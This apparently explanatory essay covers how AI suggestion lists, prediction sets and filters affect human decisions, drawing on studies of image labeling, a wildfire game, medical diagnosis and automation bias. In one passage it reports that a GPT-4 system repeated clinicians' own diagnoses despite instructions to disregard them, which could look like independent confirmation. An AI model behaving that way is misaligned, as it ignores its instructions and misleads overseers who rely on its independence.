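1. For each photograph, the researcher takes the probability that the model gave to the right animal and subtracts it from 1. If the model gave a fox a probability of .80 of being a fox, the score is .20. A high score means the model did badly.
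2. The researcher sorts the scores and takes the 18th smallest as the cutoff, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18. Say this score is .88.
3. For a new photograph, the set includes every animal with a score of .88 or less, which means a probability of at least .12.

The table applies this cutoff to two new photographs.

| Animal | Probability, photograph A | Probability, photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Red fox | .91 | .34 |
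| Coyote | .05 | .29 |
| Gray wolf | .02 | .21 |
| Dog | .01 | .13 |
| Jackal | .01 | .03 |

The set for photograph A is just the red fox. For photograph B, it is the red fox, coyote, gray wolf and dog.

The method works because the new photograph comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, so the score of its right animal is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those 20 cases, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the set includes the right animal. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though poor ones lead to larger sets.

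The 90% is an average over many photographs, and Hullman and colleagues warn that people occasionally misread it as applying to the set in front of them. Coverage could be 99% for daytime photographs and 60% for nighttime ones. If the camera moves to another forest, the old photographs may no longer be a fair comparison and the guarantee may fail.

A prediction set also does not rank its members. The cutoff only determines which animals are included, so the fox at .34 and the dog at .13 are treated the same. A designer could sort them by the model's probabilities, but these are often unreliable in neural networks, which is a main reason for using the method. The guarantee applies to the set as a whole and does not cover the order of its members.

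People therefore need their own strategy for choosing from the set, and Hullman and colleagues describe several. Some people form their own judgment and then check whether it is in the set, while others consider only what the set contains. Someone might also treat all the members as equally likely, or take the action with the least bad worst outcome. This last strategy would suit a forager whose set for a mushroom contains three edible species and one deadly one. The forager can leave the mushroom alone without knowing which species is most likely. The strategy is less useful to a doctor who must decide which of four possible diagnoses to test for first.

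### Sets and fixed lists in an image-labeling experiment

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with fixed lists in an online experiment with 600 people. Each person labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels and earning a 25-cent bonus for each right answer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no suggestions, the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a prediction set built for 95% coverage. The top-one and top-ten displays included the model's probabilities, while the prediction sets were sorted but showed no probabilities. Participants could always ignore the suggestions and search all the labels.

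Four of the 16 images were ordinary photographs like those the model was trained on. The other 12 were heavily distorted with effects such as blur, snow or frost to make them unfamiliar to the model. The researchers also classified each image as easy or hard, based on how well the model did, and by whether its prediction set was smaller or larger.

Overall, participants labeled 41% of images correctly without suggestions, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with prediction sets. The three totals with suggestions are similar, but results varied widely between types of image. Each cell in the table below gives participants' accuracy, followed in brackets by how often the display contained the right label.

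| Images | Average size of prediction set | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Unfamiliar, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Unfamiliar, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

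The comparison between one label and ten is the cleanest test of length, because both displays showed probabilities and both groups labeled images from the same pool. For easy unfamiliar images, the top label was always right, so the other nine only added wrong options. Accuracy was about four percentage points lower with ten labels, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. For hard unfamiliar images with smaller sets, the top label was always wrong, but the top ten included the right one 60% of the time. Accuracy on these images was more than twice as high with ten labels as with one.

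In the last row, participants who saw ten labels did worst. They got 30.1% right, compared with 40.9% for those who saw one label and 52.2% for those who saw none. The ten labels included the right one only 20% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people relied on them too much. Participants who saw only one label were more likely to search for a better match, whereas those who saw ten plausible labels may have thought the list was complete.

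Prediction sets avoided this loss by growing to an average of 91 labels, which kept the right one in the set 90% of the time. But participants found it only about half the time, so they did no better than people who had no suggestions. Much the same happened with hard familiar images. When people who saw ten labels answered wrongly, the right label had been on the screen 80% of the time.

Accuracy with prediction sets also appears to fall as the sets get longer. For hard familiar images, it was 74.2% when sets averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged about 51, with 90% coverage in both groups. But each image had a set of only one size, and the images with larger sets were harder for the model and may have been harder for people too. Among the hard unfamiliar images, accuracy was slightly higher with the larger sets, and people without suggestions also did much better on those images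 (52.2%, against 23.6% on the images with smaller sets). The comparison by set size is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between displays.

Image models have improved a great deal since this experiment, so the percentages would be different today, but finding the right entry in a long list is still a problem. Since then, Hullman and colleagues have asked what a person should do with a prediction set, given that the coverage guarantee doesn't tell them how to choose from it. Other researchers have stopped people from choosing outside the set. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people who had to pick from the prediction set tended to be more accurate than people who could choose any of 16 labels.

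### Narrowing the choice in a wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tried the same restriction on a series of linked decisions. They recruited 1,600 people to play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player picks one burning tile to put out, and the fire may then spread from the others. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end. An AI agent trained on the game grayed out some of the burning tiles so that players could not select them.

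The agent gives each burning tile a value, and the system rescales these values so that the best tile has 1 and the worst has 0. A setting called ε (epsilon) determines how far below the best a tile's value can be for the player to still be able to choose it. Suppose five tiles have values of 1, .95, .88, .60 and 0. With ε at .10, the player can choose between the first two, and raising ε to .15 adds the third. The player can choose only the best tile when ε is 0 and any burning tile when it is 1. The number of choices varies from step to step, depending on how many tiles have values close to the best.

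The system also adds a small random amount to the value of every tile except the best. As a result, the average result changes only slightly when ε does, which makes the best setting easier to find. Straitouri and colleagues designed a search procedure that uses this property. It divides the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play games with ε at the midpoint of each half. It drops any interval whose results are clearly worse than the best, splits the remaining ones in half, and repeats with more games each time.

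With ε at about .1, players did 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone, on a measure based on how many tiles caught fire. The agent alone was far better than unaided players, so most of the improvement came from keeping people close to its choices. But the small gain over the agent means that players added something when they chose among the tiles it rated highly.

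The researchers assigned the values of ε at random, so this was a real experiment on the number of options. But narrowing the choice also removed the tiles with the lowest values. Players may have done better because they had fewer tiles to compare, or because they could no longer pick a bad one. A version that grayed out tiles at random would have helped separate the two explanations.

Setting ε is also harder outside a game. The researchers collected 16,000 games, each with a score at the end. A hospital can't run thousands of trials to find out how many diagnoses to hide, and it may learn only months later which diagnosis was right. Straitouri and colleagues call their test a toy game and note that they used the same ε for every situation, although people may need more freedom in some than in others. An overseer also usually needs the power to reject every option, which the players didn't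 have.

### An AI list that improved doctors' own lists

The evidence for longer lists includes a study of diagnosis. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a language model that Google adapted for medical reasoning. Twenty doctors worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with two doctors per case. Each doctor first wrote a list of three to ten possible diagnoses unaided, then revised it using either search engines and other standard resources, or those resources plus AMIE. According to the study's 2023 preprint, the suggested opening question asked AMIE for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them.

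The doctors' revised lists included the right diagnosis in 51.7% of cases with AMIE and 44.4% with search. The average list grew from 6.4 entries unaided to 6.9 with search and 7.6 with AMIE. Revising took just over seven minutes in both groups, so the AI's suggestions took no longer to work through than search results.

Doctors who revised their lists with AMIE added the right diagnosis to 73 and dropped it from 11, a net gain of 62 out of 302 cases, or about 20 percentage points. Doctors who used search added it to 37 and dropped it from 12, a net gain of about 8 points. McDuff and colleagues compare the 51.7% for doctors with AMIE to 36.1% for doctors without help, which would be a smaller gain. But the case counts suggest that 36.1% was the search group's starting point, and that the AMIE group started at about 31%.

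AMIE's advantage over search was much smaller for the doctors' first choice. The right diagnosis came first in 25.2% of the lists revised with AMIE and 24.3% of those revised with search, compared with 15.9% of unaided lists. AMIE therefore helped doctors mainly by getting the right diagnosis onto their lists. It did little more than search to help them recognize the right one, and recognition matters more once a doctor has to settle on one diagnosis.

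AMIE's lists contained the right diagnosis 59.1% of the time, more often than the lists of the doctors who used it. In some cases, then, the doctors saw the right diagnosis and left it out, as a filter can, or didn't ask the question that would have brought it up.

The study compared having an AI list with not having one, and every doctor could ask for ten diagnoses, so it can't show whether five would have worked as well. The cases were also published puzzles chosen for their difficulty, and the doctors received all the relevant findings in an organized report. Long lists are most useful in such cases because an unusual diagnosis is less likely to come to mind. For a patient with an ordinary sore throat, most of the ten entries would probably be a distraction.

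### What a filter removes

A shorter list saves the overseer work, but the overseer can't choose an option that the filter has dropped and usually can't see that it is missing. Average coverage can understate these losses, because they may fall mostly on rare cases.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, built prediction sets for plant photographs covering 1,081 species, most of them rare. The standard method met its target of including the right species 90% of the time, with an average of 1.57 species per set. But for 421 species, more than a third of the total, the right name was in the set less than half the time. The method could still meet its target because common plants make up most of the photographs. Many of the threatened species are among the rare ones. In medicine, the equivalent would be a short list that handles common complaints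 well but regularly omits an aggressive cancer.

Requiring 90% coverage for every species solves this, but the average set then grows to 780 names, which nobody will read. Ding and colleagues propose a compromise that divides the model's probability for each species by how common the species is. Suppose the model assigns a photograph a probability of .30 of showing a daisy that accounts for 5% of all photographs, and .02 of showing an orchid that accounts for 0.05%. The daisy scores .30 / .05 = 6 and the orchid scores .02 / .0005 = 40, so the orchid enters the set first. This rule added one name per photograph, bringing the average set to 2.57 species, and reduced the number of species covered less than half the time from 421 to 180. The designer can also give extra weight to endangered species or, in a hospital, to dangerous diseases.

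Ding and colleagues tested the sets only on simulated users. One user always recognizes the right species if it is in the set, and another picks a name at random. A set of 780 is as good as a short one with the same coverage for the first user, but almost useless for the second. Real people fall somewhere in between, and the simulations don't account for the fatigue of reading a long list.

Filtering also gives influence to whoever does it. If an AI system reduces twelve possible plans for a hospital ward to three, it has made most of the decision before the manager sees anything. The manager may choose freely among the three, but which three are offered depends on the criteria the system was built to apply, such as low cost. This did not matter in the wildfire game, where everyone wanted to save trees. It matters when the overseer and the designer of the filter have different priorities,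 or when the overseer's job is to catch the system's mistakes. If the system wrongly rates a safe plan as dangerous and removes it, the overseer will not see the plan that would have revealed the error.

A designer can steer a choice without removing any options by changing how they are listed. Altinger and colleagues found that doctors were more willing to give up an opioid when the alert listed two alternatives of the same type. They also cite an experiment in which doctors were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment when the aggressive treatments were grouped on one line and the preferred ones were listed separately. An AI system that lists three versions of its favored plan and one version of a rival could have a similar effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

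### Checking the discarded options

An organization can estimate how much its filter loses by having someone examine a random sample of the discarded options. Suppose a reviewer looks at 300 of them and finds no important misses, meaning options that the overseer should have seen. If p is the true share of important misses among the discards, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The organization can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the discards are important misses. When a sample contains no misses, dividing 3 by its size gives approximately this upper limit. One miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 with no misses.

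An upper limit of 1% on the share of discards that are important can still allow serious losses. Suppose a system generates 10,000 possible security problems in a company's software, of which 100 are important. The filter keeps 1,000, including 60 of the important ones, and discards the other 9,000. It has lost 40% of the important problems, but these 40 are only 0.44% of the discards, so a random sample of 300 discards would miss all of them about 26% of the time. The organization should therefore convert the limit into a number of problems. One percent of 9,000 discards is 90, more than the 60 important problems the filter passed on to the overseer.

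The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every important miss. If the reviewer spots only half of them, finding none in a sample of 300 gives an upper limit of about 2%. The result applies only to the discards as a whole. If just five of the 300 sampled diagnoses were for children, finding no misses among them would leave an upper limit of about 45% for that group. Sampling rare or high-risk groups separately takes more work, but Ding and colleagues' short sets did worst in those groups.

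Another check for diagnoses doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment at the time. Once the hospital knows what was wrong with a patient, it can look up whether the right diagnosis was on the list the doctor saw, among the entries the filter removed, or missing from the system's output. A longer list would help only if the filter had removed the right diagnosis. This check takes longer, and it misses patients whose illness nobody identified. Some of them may have gone undiagnosed because the filter removed the right answer.

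## How a list of suggestions anchors the person reading it

A doctor can notice that a list omits the right diagnosis long before a hospital checks its records, but only if the doctor thinks of the condition unprompted. Reading the list may affect whether that happens.

Suppose a 50-year-old man has sudden chest pain, and an AI system gives his doctor a list of ten possible causes with a heart attack at the top. Seeing that entry first may lead the doctor to read an ambiguous blood test as support for a heart attack. The doctor may also adopt a wrong entry from further down, such as pneumonia, that they had no reason of their own to suspect. And if the real cause is a tear in the aorta, which isn't on the list, the doctor may never consider it.

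Listing alternatives should weaken the pull of the top entry, because seeing a blood clot in the lung listed second reminds the doctor that chest pain has other causes. It doesn't help the doctor think of the aortic tear, which isn't on the list. A doctor who assumes the list is complete, as Zhang and colleagues' image labelers may have done, would be anchored to the whole list instead of a single answer. A list of ten may then make the tear less likely to come to mind than a single suggestion would.

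### Ten diagnoses with and without the right one

*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura et al., 2021) tested the effect of an AI list on 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. Each physician read 16 written cases, with histories that an AI system called AI Monshin had taken from real patients. A random half of the physicians also saw the system's list of ten diagnoses. Everyone had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as right if it included the correct one. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI list contained the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16.

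| Physicians' accuracy | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis missing | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI list | 84.1% | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| Without the AI list | 72.7% | 38.6% | 56.3% |

(The control group's total implies 65 right answers in the first column instead of the 64 that the paper prints, which would make that figure 73.9%.)

The list made almost no difference overall, possibly because a gain in half the cases canceled out a loss in the other half. Neither the gain nor the loss is statistically significant, and with 11 physicians per group the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The uncertainty range for the overall difference is from about 10 points worse with the list to 12 points better.

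In the study by Harada and colleagues, the effect of the AI's list shows up only when physicians who saw it are compared, on the same cases, with physicians who did not. Harada and colleagues emphasize that the physicians with the list were far more accurate when it contained the right diagnosis, and suggest that these physicians' accuracy may depend on the AI's. But the physicians without the list show much the same pattern, mostly because the cases the AI got right were easier.

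Taken at face value, the figures imply a break-even point at a little over 40% coverage. Below that, lists that lack the right diagnosis would do more harm than the lists that contain it do good. At 80% coverage, the figures would imply a gain of about seven points. AI Monshin is not far above the break-even point. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports that its list included the right diagnosis for 45% of 381 outpatients who were later admitted to hospital. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* reports about 50%.

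The trial also counted two kinds of error among the physicians who had the list. When the right diagnosis was on it, they left it out of their answers 15.9% of the time, while physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses 27% of the time. In 14.8% of all cases, the physician wrote only wrong diagnoses from the list. This happened in 25% of interns' cases and 9.4% of fully trained physicians' cases. Some of these physicians would presumably have made the same mistakes without the list.

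*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), a second paper on the same trial, allows for that by comparing the two groups. Among physicians who saw the list, 70.2% of diagnoses matched an entry on it, compared with 55.1% among those who didn't. In the eight cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list, so that every match was a mistake, the shares were 56.1% and 39.9%. In those cases, about 16 of every 100 diagnoses by physicians who saw the list were therefore wrong entries that they probably wrote because of it.

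The two groups of physicians wrote almost the same number of diagnoses, 490 and 485, so having more suggestions did not lead to longer answers. With only three spaces to fill, each diagnosis a physician took from the list displaced one of their own, and sometimes the displaced diagnosis was correct.

The displacement was greatest among the physicians' lowest-ranked answers. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List* reports that the list raised the share of answers matching its entries by 10 percentage points for first choices and almost 19 for third choices. A doctor with a firm first idea may keep it and use the list to fill the remaining spaces. A match with any of the ten entries counted, so these figures can't show whether the top entry had more influence than the tenth.

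*Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system* (2021), a trial with medical students, reports how they responded to the tool's top suggestion. In one of its three cases, five of the nine students whose tool ranked pneumonia first wrongly adopted it, while nobody in the control group suggested pneumonia. All 15 students whose tool ranked the right disease first accepted it. The students were somewhat better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, though the numbers are tiny.

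### Deliberately wrong advice

Real AI systems tend to make mistakes on difficult cases, which doctors would often get wrong without AI, so it is hard to tell whether the AI caused a doctor's error. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

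Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors must have lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

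All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not protect them from the errors, but without an untrained group for comparison, this doesn't show that it was useless.

The trial is stronger evidence of automation bias than the Japanese one, because two groups saw the same cases, one with good advice and the other with bad advice. It is weaker evidence about lists, because the abstract refers to "diagnostic recommendations", which could mean one diagnosis per case or several. To find out whether a list reduces the effect of a wrong answer, researchers would need to give one group a single wrong diagnosis and another group the same diagnosis with nine alternatives. They would also need to vary whether the right diagnosis was among the nine.

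### Equal accuracy with a different threshold

Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the kinds of mistakes people make. For example, two doctors might each examine 200 wrist X-rays, 100 of which show a fracture.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures reported, out of 100 | 70 | 90 |
| False positives, out of 100 healthy wrists | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers, out of 200 | 160 | 160 |
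| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.38 | −0.38 |

Two doctors are each right 80% of the time. But Doctor A misses 30 fractures and puts 10 healthy wrists in plaster, while Doctor B misses 10 fractures and puts 30 healthy wrists in plaster. They are equally good at telling a broken wrist from a healthy one, but Doctor B needs less evidence before reporting a fracture.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures these two things separately. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. In this theory it is a different quantity from the "sensitivity" of a medical test, which is just the share of sick people it detects. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. If H is the share of real fractures that the doctor reports and F is the share of healthy wrists reported as broken, then

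d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so Z(.50) is 0. Z(.90) is 1.28, Z(.70) is 0.52, and Z(.10) is −1.28. Doctor A's sensitivity is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.81 when calculated from the unrounded values. A positive criterion means the person is reluctant to say yes, and a negative one means they say it readily.

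*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures to compare ways of presenting AI advice. Its 290 participants, members of the British public, judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI help. Others saw a yes-or-no recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The recommendation was right 70% of the time. The last group had a "hypothesis-driven" aid, which let them explore the evidence but made no recommendation.

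Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with having no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. With the hypothesis-driven aid, the criterion did not differ significantly from that of people without AI. Greater knowledge of the task improved participants' sensitivity but had no effect on their criterion.

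The shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, wasn't necessarily harmful here. The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Needing less evidence is a problem when an investigator is accusing a suspect, but it may not be when a doctor is ordering an urgent scan.

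The experiment tested one recommendation at a time, but it has some bearing on lists. People who could explore alternatives as well as seeing a recommendation still lowered their criterion by 0.21, about as much as those who saw only the recommendation, so access to other interpretations did not cancel the recommendation's influence. The hypothesis-driven aid, which left out the recommendation, did more to reduce anchoring, but participants spent an average of 48.5 seconds per decision with it, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

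### Judging whether the list contains the answer

Doctors reading a list of suggested diagnoses have to judge whether the right one is there at all. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration*, 20 physicians each read 20 cases with ten diagnoses from AI Monshin, and had three minutes per case to suggest up to three of their own. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the list included the right diagnosis, which it did in half of the cases. The researchers hoped this would make the physicians trust the list only when it included the right diagnosis.

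Asking physicians whether the list contained the right diagnosis didn't help. Those who answered the question diagnosed correctly in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the right diagnosis was on the list, the physicians correctly said so in 87 of 100 judgments. When it was missing, they still said it was there in 64 of 100.

Pooling the ten physicians' answers gives H = .87 and F = .64, for a sensitivity of about 0.77 and a criterion of about −0.74. The physicians could tell good lists from bad ones to some extent, but they leaned heavily toward believing the answer was there. They said yes in 151 of 200 judgments, when the correct number was 100.

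The question may even have increased their trust in the AI. At the end, the physicians who had answered it estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, while the other group estimated it at 45%. Its actual accuracy was 50%. With ten people per group, the difference between the estimates could be due to chance.

Physicians who judged the list correctly also diagnosed the patient correctly more often, in 54.5% of cases compared with 20.8%. The correct diagnosis may have led to the correct judgment of the list rather than the reverse, because a physician who recognizes appendicitis from the history can also see whether it is among the ten entries. The difference therefore doesn't show that judging the list better would improve diagnosis.

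### Long lists that are still incomplete

This tendency to assume that the answer is on the list does more harm when AI lists leave out something important. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and were asked first which conditions to consider, known as the differential diagnosis, and later for a final diagnosis. They got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. But they often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis.

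An answer passed only if it included every condition in the answer key and no wrong ones, so missing one condition out of six counted as much as missing all six. This is why the same models could have an overall accuracy of 81% to 90% across all question types on a separate measure. For example, if a model judges each of eight candidate conditions correctly 81% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all eight right only about 19% of the time and fail the other 81%.

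The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Rao and colleagues also turned off web search and any optional reasoning settings to compare the basic models. The failure rate is therefore a poor guide to what a doctor would get from a current system with those features on.

AI systems look better on other measures. In a 2026 *Science* paper by Brodeur and colleagues, summarized by the medical reference service epocrates, physicians compared differential diagnoses from a model and from senior doctors in 76 emergency cases, without knowing which were which. They rated the model's as equal or better at every stage. When patients first arrived, the model identified the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the doctors. In *Safety of a large language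 model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study of primary care in Africa, reviewers rated 83% of an AI system's responses as strong in considering alternatives and 15% as partial or incomplete.

These results don't contradict each other, because they measure completeness differently. Coverage measures only whether the patient's actual illness is on the list, whereas Rao and colleagues checked whether the list contained every condition a doctor should have considered. If the man with chest pain is having a heart attack, a list with that diagnosis at the top contains the right answer. It is still a bad list if it omits a torn aorta, because a doctor needs to consider that possibility before the diagnosis is known, and some treatments for a heart attack are dangerous if the aorta is torn.

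The length of a list is a poor guide to its completeness in this second sense. A list of ten entries could include four versions of the same heart problem and nothing about the aorta. To notice the gap, a doctor would have to think of the missing condition, and the physicians in *Facilitating Trust Calibration* failed to do this in nearly two thirds of the relevant judgments.

### Forming a judgment before seeing the list

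To reduce anchoring, overseers could write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Many experienced doctors already do something similar. In the 2021 trial, most residents and fully trained physicians said they had thought of diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns had looked at the list first. Among participants who had the list, 79% of interns' diagnoses matched it, compared with 64% of fully trained physicians'. Without the list, the shares were 53% for interns and 56% for fully trained physicians. Interns may have been more influenced partly because they read the list first, but their inexperience may also explain the difference, and only three interns had the list.

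Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), varied when physicians saw an AI's assessment. They gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases with a version of GPT-4 that ranked five possible diagnoses and suggested seven next steps. One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other group first answered using conventional resources, then entered their answers and the case into the system and received the AI's assessment. In both groups, the system could also compare the two assessments and comment on each diagnosis.

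The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, up from 75% on its initial answers. The three-point difference between the groups was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

This is weak evidence against forming your own judgment first, because the AI scored 87% on its own. When the AI is usually better than the doctor, being pulled toward it mostly improves the doctor's answers. The trial can't show how the order would affect cases where the AI is wrong, where an independent judgment should be most valuable. Even in this trial, the advice did some harm. After physicians in the AI-second group saw the AI's assessment, their scores on those key decisions rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

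The AI was also influenced by the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the AI-second cases but only 3% of the AI-first ones, even though the system had instructions to disregard the clinician's answers. A doctor who sees their own ideas repeated may take this as independent confirmation. Designers could avoid the problem by giving the AI only the case and letting the doctor compare the two lists afterwards.

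An older trial also found that advice can come too late. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2015), 297 family doctors diagnosed nine simulated patients. Doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking questions had an accuracy 6 percentage points higher than doctors without support. Doctors who gave a diagnosis first and then saw which other conditions they could not yet rule out did not do significantly better than those without support. An answer people have already committed to can also act as an anchor. But it doesn't always, since the doctors who used AMIE also wrote their own lists first and still added many correct diagnoses.

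In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who formed a judgment before seeing the AI's suggestions averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's suggestions first, but the difference was not significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became significant. That delay may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, but it would add half an hour to a morning with 20 patients.

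### Giving written reasons

Another remedy is to make people explain why they accept or reject a suggestion. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions for revising it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws: an invented theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. The suggestions appeared together on the screen, but students had to decide on each one separately, so the format was closer to a short queue than a list.

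The main comparison involved 129 students. Half only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a brief reason each time. Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who didn't. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86% compared with 81%), though this difference was not significant. Having to give reasons therefore made students more discriminating, whereas a general warning about AI might have made them reject good and bad suggestions alike.

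Deciding on each suggestion separately made no apparent difference by itself. About 31% of the students who decided one by one without giving reasons accepted all eight, compared with 32% of those who had a button for accepting everything at once. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted all eight, though some wrote reasons without much thought, such as "worth adding". Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it was factually wrong. Others objected that it didn't support their argument, which would have been an equally good reason to reject a genuine theory.

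Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without written reasons and five minutes with them. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time, or a suspicion that something was wrong with the suggestions, could have caused some of the improvement.

On these figures, requiring reasons took each student about three minutes and prevented them from accepting about one flawed suggestion. But half of the suggestions had flaws, far more than a current model would normally produce. If one in ten were flawed and students detected them at the same rate, preventing one such mistake would take about 15 minutes of writing reasons, mostly for sound suggestions.

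## More possible diagnoses, more tests

The students in the data science course could reject a flawed suggestion by thinking about it, but a doctor often has to order a test to rule out a suggested diagnosis, and the result may be wrong. A longer list of diagnoses could therefore lead to more tests, more false results, and further tests to check those results.

Suppose a 45-year-old woman has had a cough for three weeks, almost certainly from a virus. An AI system lists ten possible causes, and the seventh is lung cancer. Her doctor orders a chest X-ray to be safe. It shows a faint shadow, so she has a CT scan, which shows a small nodule that could be a scar. The doctor can now repeat the scan in a few months or take a tissue sample with a needle, which risks puncturing the lung. Each step is reasonable given the result before it, but if the nodule is harmless, none of them has helped her.

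In *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, Marcin, Hautz and colleagues (2023) warn that software that lists rare diagnoses for patients with common symptoms may lead to extensive and expensive testing that would not otherwise have happened. Ranji (2026), a physician who regularly uses AI in his practice, writes in *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis* that it is not known whether AI-assisted diagnosis increases testing, though he finds it plausible. He also worries that extra tests would delay diagnosis for other patients where scanners and specialists are in fixed supply.

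### How false positives add up

While the sensitivity of a medical test is the share of sick people it detects, its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A test with 95% specificity gives a false positive to 5 in every 100 people who don't have the condition. If a healthy patient takes n such tests and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

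1 − .95^n.

If each test independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, a patient with none of the listed conditions has a 14% chance of at least one false positive from three tests, 40% from ten and 64% from twenty. A patient who has one of ten listed conditions can still get a false positive on the other nine tests, and the chance of at least one is 37%. With a list of three, only two tests can give a false positive, and the chance falls to just under 10%.

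Errors are often not independent in practice. A recent infection, for example, may disturb several blood tests at once. The false positives then fall on fewer than 40% of patients, but ten tests still produce an average of half a false positive per patient.

How strongly a positive result indicates a condition depends on how likely the condition was before the test. The table shows what happens when 10,000 patients take a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

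| Probability before the test | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Lengthening a list of possible diagnoses mostly adds unlikely ones. A positive test result for an unlikely diagnosis is usually wrong, even though a positive result is nearly conclusive for a diagnosis at the top of the list.

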